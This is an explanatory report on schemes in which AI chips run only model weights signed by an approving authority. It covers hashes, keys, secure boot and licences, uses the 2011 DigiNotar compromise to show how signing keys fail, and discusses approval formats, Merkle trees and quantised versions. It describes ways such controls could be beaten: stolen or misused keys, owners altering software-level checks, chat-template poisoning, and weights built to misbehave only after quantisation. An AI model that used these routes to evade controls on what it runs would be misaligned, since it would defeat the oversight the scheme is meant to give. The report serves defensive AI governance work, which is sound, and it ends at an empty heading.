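# Who signs approved AI model weights, and how the signing keys are guarded and revoked

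## How a chip would check that model weights are approved

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy and enough specialised processors, known as AI chips, can run the model. Weight signing is a proposed way to control which models run. An approving body would digitally sign the weights it accepts, and AI chips would refuse to run unsigned weights.

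Such a scheme would depend on a few secret numbers called signing keys. Whoever controls the keys would decide what runs on the chips that check for approval, and a thief with a copy could approve anything. No such scheme for model weights appears to be in operation, so the evidence comes from designs for governable AI chips and from older systems that use signing keys. These include the certificates that identify websites and the signatures on firmware, the low-level software inside a device. Any conclusions about model weights drawn from those older systems are inferences.

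### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. A model with 175 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 350 gigabytes, but its SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different hash.

Finding a second file with the same hash as a given one would take around 2^256 attempts by blind search. Finding any two files that share a hash would take fewer, around 2^128, but both are out of reach for any computer. If such pairs were easy to make, a dishonest developer could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval and run the other.

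A digital signature uses a matching pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, while anyone may have the public key. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature *s* on a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "yes" if the private key produced *s* on exactly that message and, for all practical purposes, "no" otherwise. The public key cannot be used to make signatures, so a manufacturer can safely put it in every chip.

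Signing systems usually have a chain of keys so that an authority can use its most important key, the root key, as seldom as possible. The manufacturer builds the public half of the root key into the chip. The authority uses the private half to sign short certificates, each of which certifies an issuing key that staff use for day-to-day approvals. Each approval comes with the certificate for its issuing key, so a chip that holds only the root public key can accept approvals from issuing keys it has not previously stored.

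Secure boot checks the chip's own software in the same way. At power-up, the chip runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and each piece checks the one after. Weight signing would depend on secure boot, since an owner who could install altered firmware could remove the weight check. Whoever signs the firmware can also change the check, so the firmware key needs as much protection as the keys that approve models.

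In remote attestation, the chip produces a signature instead of checking one. It uses its own private key to sign a report about its identity and the software or weights it has loaded. The party asking for the report first sends a fresh random number, which the chip must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

### One load, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to run a set of weights *W*. The signing authority has already issued an approval, a short signed statement that contains the hash of *W* and any conditions attached to it.

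1. The operator gives the chip the weights, the approval and the certificate for the issuing key.
2. The chip checks the signature on the certificate against the root public key it holds. If the answer is yes, it accepts the issuing key.
3. The chip checks the signature on the approval against that issuing key.
4. The chip hashes *W* itself and compares the result with the hash in the approval.
5. If every check succeeds, the chip runs the weights. If any fails, it refuses.

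If an attacker alters even one weight, the chip rejects the weights at step 4. If the attacker also writes a new approval for the altered weights, the chip rejects it at step 3, and if they create a new issuing key to sign that approval, the chip rejects the key at step 2. The chip can make all of these checks without an internet connection.

The same strictness also burdens honest users. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and therefore the hash, so each fine-tuned version would need a new approval. The chip must also run the same bytes it hashed, so nobody can be allowed to swap them in memory between step 4 and step 5. Operators split large models across many chips, so no single chip receives the whole file, which complicates the choice of what the signature should cover.

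### Approval, licence and report

Discussions of AI chips often run together three signed statements that do different jobs.

| | Approval of weights | Licence to use a chip | Chip's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | These exact weights may run | This chip may operate until a given date | This chip loaded this software or these weights |
| Signer | Signing authority | Manufacturer or regulator | The chip |
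| Checker | The chip | The chip | An outside party |
| If it is missing | The weights do not run | The chip stops or slows down | Nothing stops by itself |

Most of the published work concerns licences and reports. In *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, the pseudonymous forum writer porby (2023) suggested that AI chips should disable themselves unless they receive a periodic "green light" from a regulator, who would withhold it from owners that refuse audits or cannot show where their chips came from. A reader who replied described the simplest form of such a licence, a signed file with the chip's hardware ID and the licence's period of validity, which can be checked with a public key even on a network with no outside connection. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call a similar idea "offline licensing"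 and treat it separately from verifiable reports on training and use.

A general licence of this kind doesn't specify a model, so a chip with a valid one will run any weights. A chip that only checks approvals will run approved weights for anyone, including a smuggler. The labels in the literature are confusing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of chip mechanisms, uses "remote attestation via cryptographic licensing" to describe a chip that slows or halts when its authorisation expires. This is a licence, although "attestation" suggests a report from the chip.

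### Where the idea comes from

The proposal dates back to at least 2023, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that hardware could check each "software object" before running it (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). At first, the check could simply look for the signature of an authorised software producer. Russell turned to hardware because policing the spread of software seemed to him essentially impossible, whereas only a handful of producers make high-end chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He did not mention model weights by name, and his authorised signer was the software producer, while later proposals tend to give that role to a regulator or a group of states.

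Russell regarded the signature as a stopgap. He preferred software that comes with its own proof of safety, which the chip could check efficiently without a licensing authority. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its programme on this idea, known as proof-carrying code. A graphics processor (GPU, the usual kind of AI chip) would run only code with a checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. If this worked, it would remove the approvers and most of the problems with their keys. However, it suits model weights poorly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Somebody would also have to write the specification and decide when to change it. Tegmark and Omohundro foresee voting rules for such updates, which would shift some of the power that signing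 keys confer to the voters.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware, software and any required operating licence were valid and up to date. Such a module could hold a check on model weights, but CNAS was mainly concerned with export controls, and its licences apply to chips rather than weights.

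*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) has a short passage that comes closest to describing weight signing in a detailed chip design. The proposed flexHEG system would put a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside an enclosure that wipes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could enforce rules that a chosen group, up to a quorum of states, can update. A chip whose licence or rules had expired would fall back to a restrictive baseline. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign a specific model, running with specific safeguards, as "safe", and even a chip on the baseline would then run it. They note that if authorities signed most popular models, most chips that serve users could work without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. They also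 warn that deciding who may grant such signatures would take great care, and that an irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release.

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that a GPU should load a model's tensors (the arrays that hold its weights) only if they have a certificate from a compliance authority, much as browsers look for a website's certificate. The proposal responds to concerns about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the monitoring that companies apply to their own services. To spare hobbyists and researchers, the requirement could apply only to models above some level of danger.

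The author puts the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. This is the weak point, because CUDA runs on a computer the owner controls, and a determined owner could try to alter it or keep an old version. One reader replied that the check would be better in the chip itself, as on Apple's devices. The author has also built a proof of concept on SEV-SNP, a security feature of AMD processors, but Ansari considers that feature less relevant to frontier AI because it mainly protects the central processor, while the model runs on the accelerator.

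A newsletter proposal would make open publication the condition for approval. Chips would compute a checksum of the weights and refuse any that their developer had not published, and continued training would need the agreement of several parties. This would eliminate secret models, but it would also give everyone access to every powerful model.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. He bases the ratings on published literature and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. None of the 20 mechanisms checks whether model weights are approved, so any rating for such a check has to be inferred from related mechanisms.

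Remote attestation is near-term where it builds on security features in chips already on sale. For example, NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has keys fused into it at manufacture, secure boot and signed reports. Making remote attestation withstand a state with physical access to the chip requires R&D, as do hardware-enforced licensing and the flexHEG design. Using several parties' signatures to control training runs is speculative, and no prototype exists.

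Checking a signature takes little circuitry. Ansari cites a design for chip licences in which a block of about 40,000 transistors verifies a signature; 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. He doubts that the circuitry would stay this small once it included defences against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage. Commercial security features were designed for cloud customers who share a machine, and they do little against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. He also reports that the H100's protected mode does not cover jobs that span several GPUs, which would be a serious limit for large models. However, his source for this dates from April 2025, and NVIDIA had by then indicated that its next generation would cover such jobs.

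A weight check could probably be available soon for chip owners who cooperate, but one that works when owners don't cooperate still needs research. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who approved the weights, but not whether they are safe. A website certificate is useful because the authority that issues it can confirm who controls a web address, and there is no comparable fact to confirm about a model. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* concedes that nobody knows how to determine conclusively whether a model is safe, and proposes a weaker test, which is whether the weights are the ones the developer originally released. Russell likewise acknowledged to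 the senators that no one could yet write down a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. A signing scheme can therefore enforce a judgement about a model, but it can't ensure that the judgement is right.

The keys can fail even if judgement about models is perfect. The chip's calculation uses only the public key, the message and the signature, so it accepts any valid signature, regardless of who used the private key or why. A thief who copies an issuing key can sign approvals that are indistinguishable from real ones, and a thief who steals a root key can also create new issuing keys. Even if no key is stolen, an insider can misuse one, or an official can sign a model after a careless or corrupt review. An honest signer can also be coerced, for example by a government with a secret order or a criminal with a threat.

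A withheld signature does the opposite harm by stopping a model that ought to run. One critic of porby's green light objected that whoever controlled it would hold a kill switch over any large GPU system that runs critical infrastructure. If approvals of weights never expire, an authority that stops signing blocks only new models and new versions, including security fixes. If approvals need renewal, it eventually also shuts down models that people already rely on.

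## The DigiNotar compromise of 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signatures browsers use to check which public key belongs to which website. In July 2011 an intruder used its signing keys to create hundreds of false certificates. Someone then used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran for most of August, and by 20 September the company was bankrupt. DigiNotar had kept its keys in tamper-resistant hardware in a guarded room and required two people to approve each ordinary request. These precautions failed, and a weight-signing authority would probably start with much the same ones.

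The fullest account comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August and that later continued the investigation for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes what Fox-IT's investigators found in about 400 disk images from 265 systems. They had limited time, and the intruder could have altered some of the data they relied on, so some of their most important conclusions are about what they could not rule out.

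### From break-in to bankruptcy

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. It sold certificates for websites, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services. The most widely used browsers and operating systems trusted its root certificate, so they accepted any website certificate it signed, even for companies that had never been its customers.

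| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the protected network that holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder creates the first false certificate, for Google |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the breach |
| 4 August | Mass interception begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user makes the false Google certificate public |
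| 1 September | DigiNotar's status service starts rejecting unknown certificates |
| 3 September | The Dutch state withdraws its trust and steps in to run the company |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The intruder created 283 false certificates on 10 July, then 124 more on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July. The last batch came a day after DigiNotar detected the breach, but the company told Fox-IT that this batch only duplicated the previous one. It also said that earlier measures had kept the certificates from getting out. The total of 531 is a minimum, because investigators recognised the false certificates by conspicuous names such as Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA, and one for an ordinary Dutch business would not have stood out.

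Investigators know of one false certificate that was used on a large scale, and it covered all of Google's subdomains. DigiNotar confirmed it as valid to browsers at 298,140 internet addresses. That figure only roughly indicates the number of victims, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never checked with DigiNotar. Fox-IT traced 95% of the addresses to Iran and found that most of the others it sampled belonged to services that hide a user's location. It concluded that the attack was aimed almost exclusively at people in Iran. The attackers could have read victims' emails and captured their passwords, and with control of an email account they could have reset passwords for other accounts.

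Another certificate authority, Comodo, had suffered a breach in March 2011 that also led to false certificates, so certificate authorities had three months' warning that attackers wanted to use their keys. On one server, the DigiNotar intruder left a Persian phrase that had also been found after the Comodo breach. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, an anonymous hacker who had claimed responsibility for the first attack also claimed the second. Anyone could have copied the phrase or made the claim, but Fox-IT found several independent traces that led to Iran.

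### One password for every CA server

DigiNotar had spent a good deal on physical security. Staff entered the CA server room through a pair of interlocked doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check. Network security was much weaker. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, Fox-IT's chief executive, Prins (2011), reported strong indications that staff could reach the servers over the company's management network. All the CA servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator's username and password gave access to them all, and the password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

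Hoogstraaten and colleagues state in their summary that the intruder compromised all eight CA servers. In their detailed findings they name six, and the 531 known forged certificates came from only two. However, the shared administrator account gave the intruder access to all eight, and the investigators could not show that any server was untouched.

DigiNotar also maintained its systems poorly. Its public web servers ran outdated software with known vulnerabilities, and Prins found no antivirus protection on the servers he investigated. A system meant to block intrusions ran on its default settings in front of the firewall, where it produced many false alarms. DigiNotar could not give investigators a complete list of its equipment.

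When DigiNotar first sought an investigation, in late July, it asked the company that regularly tested and audited its security. That company's report identified two compromised CA servers, far fewer than Fox-IT later did. Fox-IT recommended changing penetration testers from time to time. It also recommended having different people administer systems and manage firewalls, because an administrator wants systems to be convenient and a firewall operator should want them locked down.

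### Active keys

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs without releasing them. The HSM was connected to the network, and software on the CA servers sent it certificates to sign. An intruder who controlled a CA server could therefore request signatures without stealing a key, provided that the relevant key was active.

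To activate a key, an authorised employee inserted a smartcard into the HSM and entered a PIN. The CA software then signed incoming requests automatically, so the card and PIN controlled when signing could begin but did not check each signature. Staff applied the two-person rule to ordinary requests in a separate administrative application, which passed approved requests to the CA server. A request that reached the server by another route could be signed without any review.

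The intruder could have abused a key only if it was active between 1 July and the end of the intrusion. DigiNotar had no records of when staff inserted or removed the smartcards. The HSM kept its own log only briefly and lost it whenever someone switched the device off. The manufacturer recommended storing the log on a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

Investigators found indirect evidence in the revocation lists that signing keys had been left active. A CA regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn, and it can sign this list only while its key is active. DigiNotar ran dozens of separate issuers, each with its own name, for itself and for clients such as the notaries' professional body. The logs recorded automatically generated revocation lists for 62 of these issuers, including DigiNotar's own root CAs; 27 of the 62 were on a test server. Their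 keys must have been active when the lists were signed, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that some had been active all the time. Signing the lists automatically had kept the keys available to anyone who controlled the servers.

The keys used in a service for CCV, a company that handles electronic payments in shops, were apparently safe. The intruder also broke into the CCV server and installed password-cracking tools on it, but DigiNotar said that the smartcard for the keys had been in a vault throughout the intrusion, and the server's log showed no activity in that period. Fox-IT accepted this, and the CCV certificates were the only ones it did not consider suspect. Like the CCV server, a server for taxi drivers' certificates had no automatic revocation lists, and its keys may also have been inactive, but Fox-IT could not clear them without a record of the smartcard.

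### Why nobody could list every forgery

The CA servers stored their own logs, and the intruder had full administrator rights on those servers, so the logs could have been altered. Investigators could treat suspicious entries as clues, but they could not rule out misuse because a log had no such entries.

The CA software signed blocks of its log so that staff could detect alterations, and all but two of the log files passed the check. The check could not reveal events that the software had never recorded. On 2 July someone, presumably the intruder, switched off logging for eight hours on the server that issued government certificates. Another server's log had a gap of about six and a half hours in the night after the first mass forgery. The intruder could also have erased evidence by backing up the database and logs, issuing certificates and then restoring the backup. The intruder may even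 have been able to bypass the CA software by sending requests straight to the HSM.

DigiNotar's software also logged the name on each certificate without the serial number, which a CA needs to revoke it. Investigators recovered the serial numbers of 332 of the 531 forgeries from the databases. DigiNotar had revoked the same number in July, in successive batches of 128, 129 and 75, according to Prins. One more forgery, the Google certificate, came to light through the Gmail user's post. For the other 198, Fox-IT knew that a forgery existed but could not identify the certificate to revoke.

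Investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some may have come from software errors or abandoned requests, but one, found in a deleted database file, belonged to the Google certificate. Because DigiNotar's management software had no record of that number, staff could revoke the Google certificate only by creating another certificate with the same number and revoking that one.

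Even a complete list of serial numbers might not have been enough to identify every forgery. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the CA software might be able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. A certificate that appeared to predate the break-in might therefore be forged. Because nobody could tell the good certificates from the bad, industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke them all. De Tomas Colatin, in *DigiNotar (2011)*, gives the same reason for the blacklisting of every certificate the company had issued.

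### Forty days without a warning

DigiNotar used an automated test to compare the certificates it had issued with its administrative records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately revealed certificates that nobody had ordered. The company revoked the forgeries it could find. On 28 July it discovered that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked the status of a false certificate, but by the end of the month it believed the incident was over.

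DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government about the attack. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists this failure as the first major issue in the case. DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police on 5 September, 48 days after detecting it.

The mass interception began 16 days after DigiNotar detected the breach, so an early warning might have prevented much of it. DigiNotar could not have revoked the Google certificate in July because it did not know the certificate existed. But browser makers could have stopped trusting the whole company, as they did within about a week of the fraud becoming public.

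The discovery came from outside DigiNotar, when Google's Chrome browser blocked a Gmail user in Iran from visiting the site. Chrome had an additional check for certificates presented as Google's. The user posted the warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day.

Other browsers had relied on DigiNotar's status service. When a browser visits a secure site, it can send the certificate's serial number to the CA to check that the certificate is still valid. Prins explains that the service normally answered "good" for any number that DigiNotar had not revoked, even one it had no record of. This followed the technical standard, and it meant that the service had answered "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times by the time DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August.

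On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule on 1 September, so the service returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from DigiNotar's administrative records. This blocked forgeries with unknown serial numbers before anyone had found them. It could not catch forgeries that copied a genuine serial number, and it did not help people whose software did not check whether certificates had been revoked.

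### Withdrawing trust from a working government

On 2 September, Fox-IT found that the intruder had broken into the server for government certificates. Investigators had no proof of a false government certificate, and the surviving log files on that server passed their integrity check. But two serial numbers remained unexplained, and a forgery was possible. In effect, DigiNotar had to show that its keys had been safe, and it no longer had the records to do so. On 3 September, the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already removed the company then did so.

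DigiNotar's certificates supported public services such as a login system for citizens and the registration of vehicles and property, and lawyers, notaries and bailiffs also depended on them. DigiNotar did not finish revoking its government certificates and legally binding signature certificates until 28 September, more than three weeks after the state had renounced them. Most of the remaining public certificates lasted until 1 November. The tax administration kept its certificates even then, adding security measures and accepting what Fox-IT described as minimal remaining risks. Investigators could not shut down two systems to copy their disks because the systems were too critical. The delays suggest that a state may need months to stop depending on a signing authority, even if it can declare that authority untrustworthy in a day.

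### Requirements for a weight-signing authority

Fox-IT drew general lessons for certificate authorities. Applied to model weights, the case suggests the following requirements, all of which are inferences.

1. Keys should be active only during a planned signing session, and somebody other than the signing staff should record every activation. The root key should stay offline between sessions.
2. The device that signs should itself check that enough approvers have agreed. A request that skipped the review should not get a signature.
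3. The authority should sign lists of withdrawn approvals with a separate key, so that routine announcements never require the issuing key to be active.
4. Signing systems should send their logs at once to a machine that their administrators cannot alter. Each entry should contain the hash of the approved weights, since chips would need it to reject a false approval.
5. An independent check should compare every signature with a recorded decision to approve. If the check stops working, signing should stop too.
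6. No single account should give access to all signing systems, and the people who run them should not also control the firewall or the logs. Outside testers should change regularly.
7. Any service that answers questions about approvals should treat one it has no record of as invalid.
8. The authority should have to warn chip makers, governments and developers of a suspected breach within a fixed time, even if it does not yet know the extent.
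9. Operators of essential services should have a tested way to move to another key or authority before they need it.

Some of these requirements would be easier to meet for model weights than for websites. DigiNotar's databases held about 124,000 certificates, which helps explain why it automated signing. An authority that approved only major models might sign a few times a week and could leave its keys deactivated the rest of the time. This advantage would shrink if it also had to approve fine-tuned versions.

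Genuine approvals would also be easier to tell from false ones. DigiNotar's status service identified certificates by serial number, which a forger might copy, but a false approval for different weights must contain a different hash. If the authority kept a reliable list of approved hashes outside the signing system, it could re-sign the genuine approvals after a breach. The list would also need to include any conditions attached to each approval, because a thief could sign a new approval for the same weights with looser conditions.

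False approvals of model weights would probably be harder to detect than false website certificates. A website certificate names an identity, and the real owner of that identity can recognise a false one. Google knew which certificates it used and had built a check for them into its browser. The victims also had good reason to complain. An approval of weights permits a computation, and the person who loads falsely approved weights usually wants them to run. Their chip would show no warning, and an outsider who saw an unfamiliar hash could not tell whether it was legitimate unless the authority published its approvals.

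Browsers' requests to DigiNotar's status service also left a record of where people had encountered the false certificate. A chip that checks approvals offline would send no such requests, so the authority might never learn how many chips had accepted a false approval. Browsers that checked the certificate's status would refuse it once it was revoked, but a chip without a connection would keep running the weights until someone delivered the revocation to it, which might be too late.

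## Deciding what the signature covers

A signature covers only the contents of the approval. If the approval contains only a hash of the weights, the chip will run them for any owner and any purpose, with no end date. An authority that wants to set limits has to write them into the approval in a form the chip can check before signing it.

### The fields of an approval

Firmware engineers have dealt with a similar problem. A firmware update comes with a manifest, a short signed file that describes the update. *RFC 9124* matches each item in a manifest to the attacks it prevents. The format below adapts that list to model weights.

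| Field | Attack or mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Type of statement and format version | The chip mistakes another signed file, such as a firmware update, for an approval |
| Hash and total size of the weights | Someone alters the weights or adds data to the end |
| Number format and layout | The chip reads the right bytes in the wrong way |
| Model name, version and developer | Approvers sign for a different model from the one they reviewed |
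| Permitted chips and uses | An operator moves weights approved for a supervised data centre to chips elsewhere |
| Serial number | The authority withdraws the wrong one of two approvals for the same weights |
| Issue date | Investigators cannot tell which approvals to re-examine after a breach |
| Lifetime | The chip accepts an approval long after the review behind it is out of date |
| Issuing key and algorithm | The chip checks the signature with the wrong key or method |

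Someone who steals the key can write any issue date, so the date helps investigators only if they can check it against an independent record.

The chip should ignore the model's name. Moran and colleagues forbid devices to base any decision on text meant for people, and the hash already identifies the weights exactly. Before signing, however, approvers rely on the name because they don't recognise models by their hashes. Malware on a signing machine could replace the hash without changing the name, and the resulting signature would be valid. To prevent this, approvers could hash the weights on separate machines and compare the results with the hash in the approval.

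Limits on use are worth including only if the chip can check whether they are met. A chip could check its own model number, its firmware version or, in some designs, how many other chips it is connected to, but it could not detect whether an operator was using a chatbot for teaching or for fraud.

Serial numbers for models would have to work differently from those for firmware. A device runs one version of its firmware, so it can refuse any update with a lower number than the one it already has. This stops attackers from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. A chip may run many models, and the same rule would block older ones as soon as it loaded something newer. The chip would need a separate minimum number for each model, and protected memory to store these minimums.

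Lifetimes also let an authority withdraw approval by not renewing it, but they depend on a trustworthy clock. Moran and colleagues warn that a device with a faulty clock may accept an old update as new. They also advise that the last firmware for a discontinued device should never expire. An authority that approved a model for essential services would need a similar policy in case the authority closed.

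Models also come with other files, such as a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and a chat template, which adds standard text around each message. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses chat templates and succeeds when developers sign only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

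Signing the extra files, such as templates, protects an operator from outsiders, but it does less to restrict the operator, who can usually type whatever a malicious template would have added. An authority would need to sign these files mainly when its approval depended on them, for example if it had approved a model only with a particular safety filter. Even correcting a typo in a signed template would then require a new approval.

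### Checking 140 gigabytes in pieces

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, another word for weights, and each takes up two bytes. The file is 140 GB. The authority cuts it into 140 pieces of 1 GB, hashes each piece and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. For each pair of neighbouring hashes, it computes

parent = SHA-256(left hash followed by right hash).

This turns 140 hashes into 70, and repeating it gives 35, 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. Whenever a level has an odd number of hashes, the authority adds a filler. The authority includes the last hash, called the root, in the approval.

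To check one piece, a chip hashes it and combines the result with a neighbouring hash at each of the eight levels. The operator supplies the eight neighbouring hashes, which total 256 bytes. If the final hash matches the approved root, the piece is genuine and in the right position. To get an altered piece accepted, an operator would have to break the hash function by finding different data that produces the same root.

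A plain list of all 140 hashes would take only 4,480 bytes, so the tree saves little here. It saves more as the pieces get smaller. With 1 MB pieces, the list would be about 4.5 MB, while checking a piece with the tree would take 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Small pieces suit a chip with little protected memory, since the chip must protect each piece from alteration until it has finished checking it.

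A Merkle tree also helps when operators split a model across many chips, because each chip can check its own share. The authority would have to divide the file the same way the operator divides the model. The chips would also have to confirm that they were all using the same root. Otherwise an operator could combine parts of two approved models into a third that nobody had reviewed.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. If each parameter takes up four bytes, hashing 140 GB at the same speed would take nearly ten minutes. An ordinary hash function works through a file in order because each step depends on the one before, but a GPU can hash many pieces of a Merkle tree at once. By hashing on the GPU, Gan and Ghodsi checked models up to 269 times as fast as with their CPU baseline.

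Sentry was built for honest users who want to detect tampering, and because it is software, an uncooperative owner could leave it out. It also copies the signer's private key into GPU memory, which a signing authority should avoid. The authority can hash the weights on any fast machine and send only the short approval to the device that guards the key for signing.

### Every changed version needs its own approval

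Many people run quantised models, whose weights are stored in a smaller number format than the original's. Quantising the 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink it from 140 GB to about 35 GB. The smaller model may behave much like the original, but its hash is different. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, says that developers must sign each model they produce by retraining, fine-tuning, quantising or otherwise altering an existing one.

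The authority could hash the weights in a fixed order instead of hashing the file. Different file formats can arrange the same weights differently, so if the signature covered the file's hash, converting the weights to another format would require a new approval.

Quantisation is harder to deal with because it changes the numbers themselves. An authority might approve the original and let anyone confirm that a smaller version came from it by repeating the conversion, if enough information is published to do so. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked for that information in 198 of the most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded everything their test required. This is partly because the format has no field for the software environment used in the conversion, and it does not show that the conversions are impossible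 to repeat.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight quantised files from four collections that had disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the four-bit files. Once they also specified how the publisher had treated each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven of the eight files on one common type of processor. Holding that setting constant gave identical results on all the platforms they tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06% worse on a standard measure. An authority could therefore require a fixed conversion process and check that the results match exactly.

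Accepting files that are only close to the expected result would be riskier. Liu and Tsai found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights in small steps without the changes standing out from harmless rounding differences, and that a targeted change escaped their statistical test. Even an exact match does not make the smaller model safe, because a malicious developer can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly after an honest conversion. So the authority would have to test the quantised version as well as confirm where it came from.

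Fine-tuning would add far more work. An authority that approves 50 new models a year, each in six number formats, must issue 300 approvals. If developers also make 100 fine-tuned versions of each model, in all six formats, the total rises to 30,300 a year, or 83 a day. These figures are invented, but public repositories already hold many more models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about 2 million on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing them.

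Some fine-tuned versions consist of an adapter, a small file of changes that software applies to the original weights. If chips checked only the original weights, an owner could use an adapter to change an approved model at will. Adapters would need approval too, preferably each for use with one particular model.

The authority could reduce the number of signatures by putting a day's approvals into a Merkle tree and signing the root. The issuing key could then stay inactive for most of the day, but somebody would still have to review every version. The authority would probably limit that work by exempting models below some level of capability or by letting accredited developers approve their own minor changes. An exemption requires a reliable way to measure capability, and letting developers approve changes would create more keys to guard.

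### What existing model signatures prove

Developers already sign models to protect users from tampering. The main standard is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing specification, or OMS. Under OMS, a program lists all the files in a release with their hashes and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is in a separate file, so developers do not have to change the model. Users can then check that the files came from the expected developer and that nobody has altered them since they were signed.

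Developers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a service for signing software. With Sigstore, a developer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity. A public log records the signing. *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a Sigstore tool that signs and checks models this way. Developers who use it don't have to guard a key for years, but the method would be awkward for a chip without a network connection. The certificate would usually have expired by the time the chip loaded the model, so the chip would need separate evidence that the developer had signed while the certificate was valid.

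None of these signatures shows that a model is officially approved or safe. OMS accepts keys that developers generate and certify themselves, so anyone can produce a valid signature on any model. The Coalition for Secure AI points out, however, that signers can attach claims about a model, such as a test score. An authority could add "approved for these chips until this date" as another claim, but chips would have to accept that claim only if it was signed with the authority's key.

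A chip could require both the developer's signature and the authority's approval. A thief with the authority's key would then also need a recognised developer's key, although somebody would have to decide which developers the chip should recognise. Moran and colleagues make a similar distinction for firmware, between the right to create it and the right to declare it fit for use, and a device can demand proof of both.

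By 2026 several large companies were signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that, since March 2025, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One signed entry, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is 131 GB, close to the size in the example above. Another NVIDIA documentation page describes full coverage of the catalogue as an eventual goal, so the claim may not extend to models from other publishers. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures on all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. IBM also signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* still calls the feature "experimental".

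Model-sharing sites have been slower to make signing automatic. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's data science site, that signed models as people uploaded them. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (June 2026) introduced a way for automated systems to publish under a verified identity without a stored password. This controls who can upload a model but does not sign its weights.

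Existing practice offers a tested way to describe and sign large models, but little experience of making machines refuse unsigned ones. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand when they downloaded models to run. NVIDIA's deployment software automatically compares checksums to confirm that files are intact, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* presents the signature check as a separate procedure for users to carry out.

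### An algorithm that lasts as long as the chip

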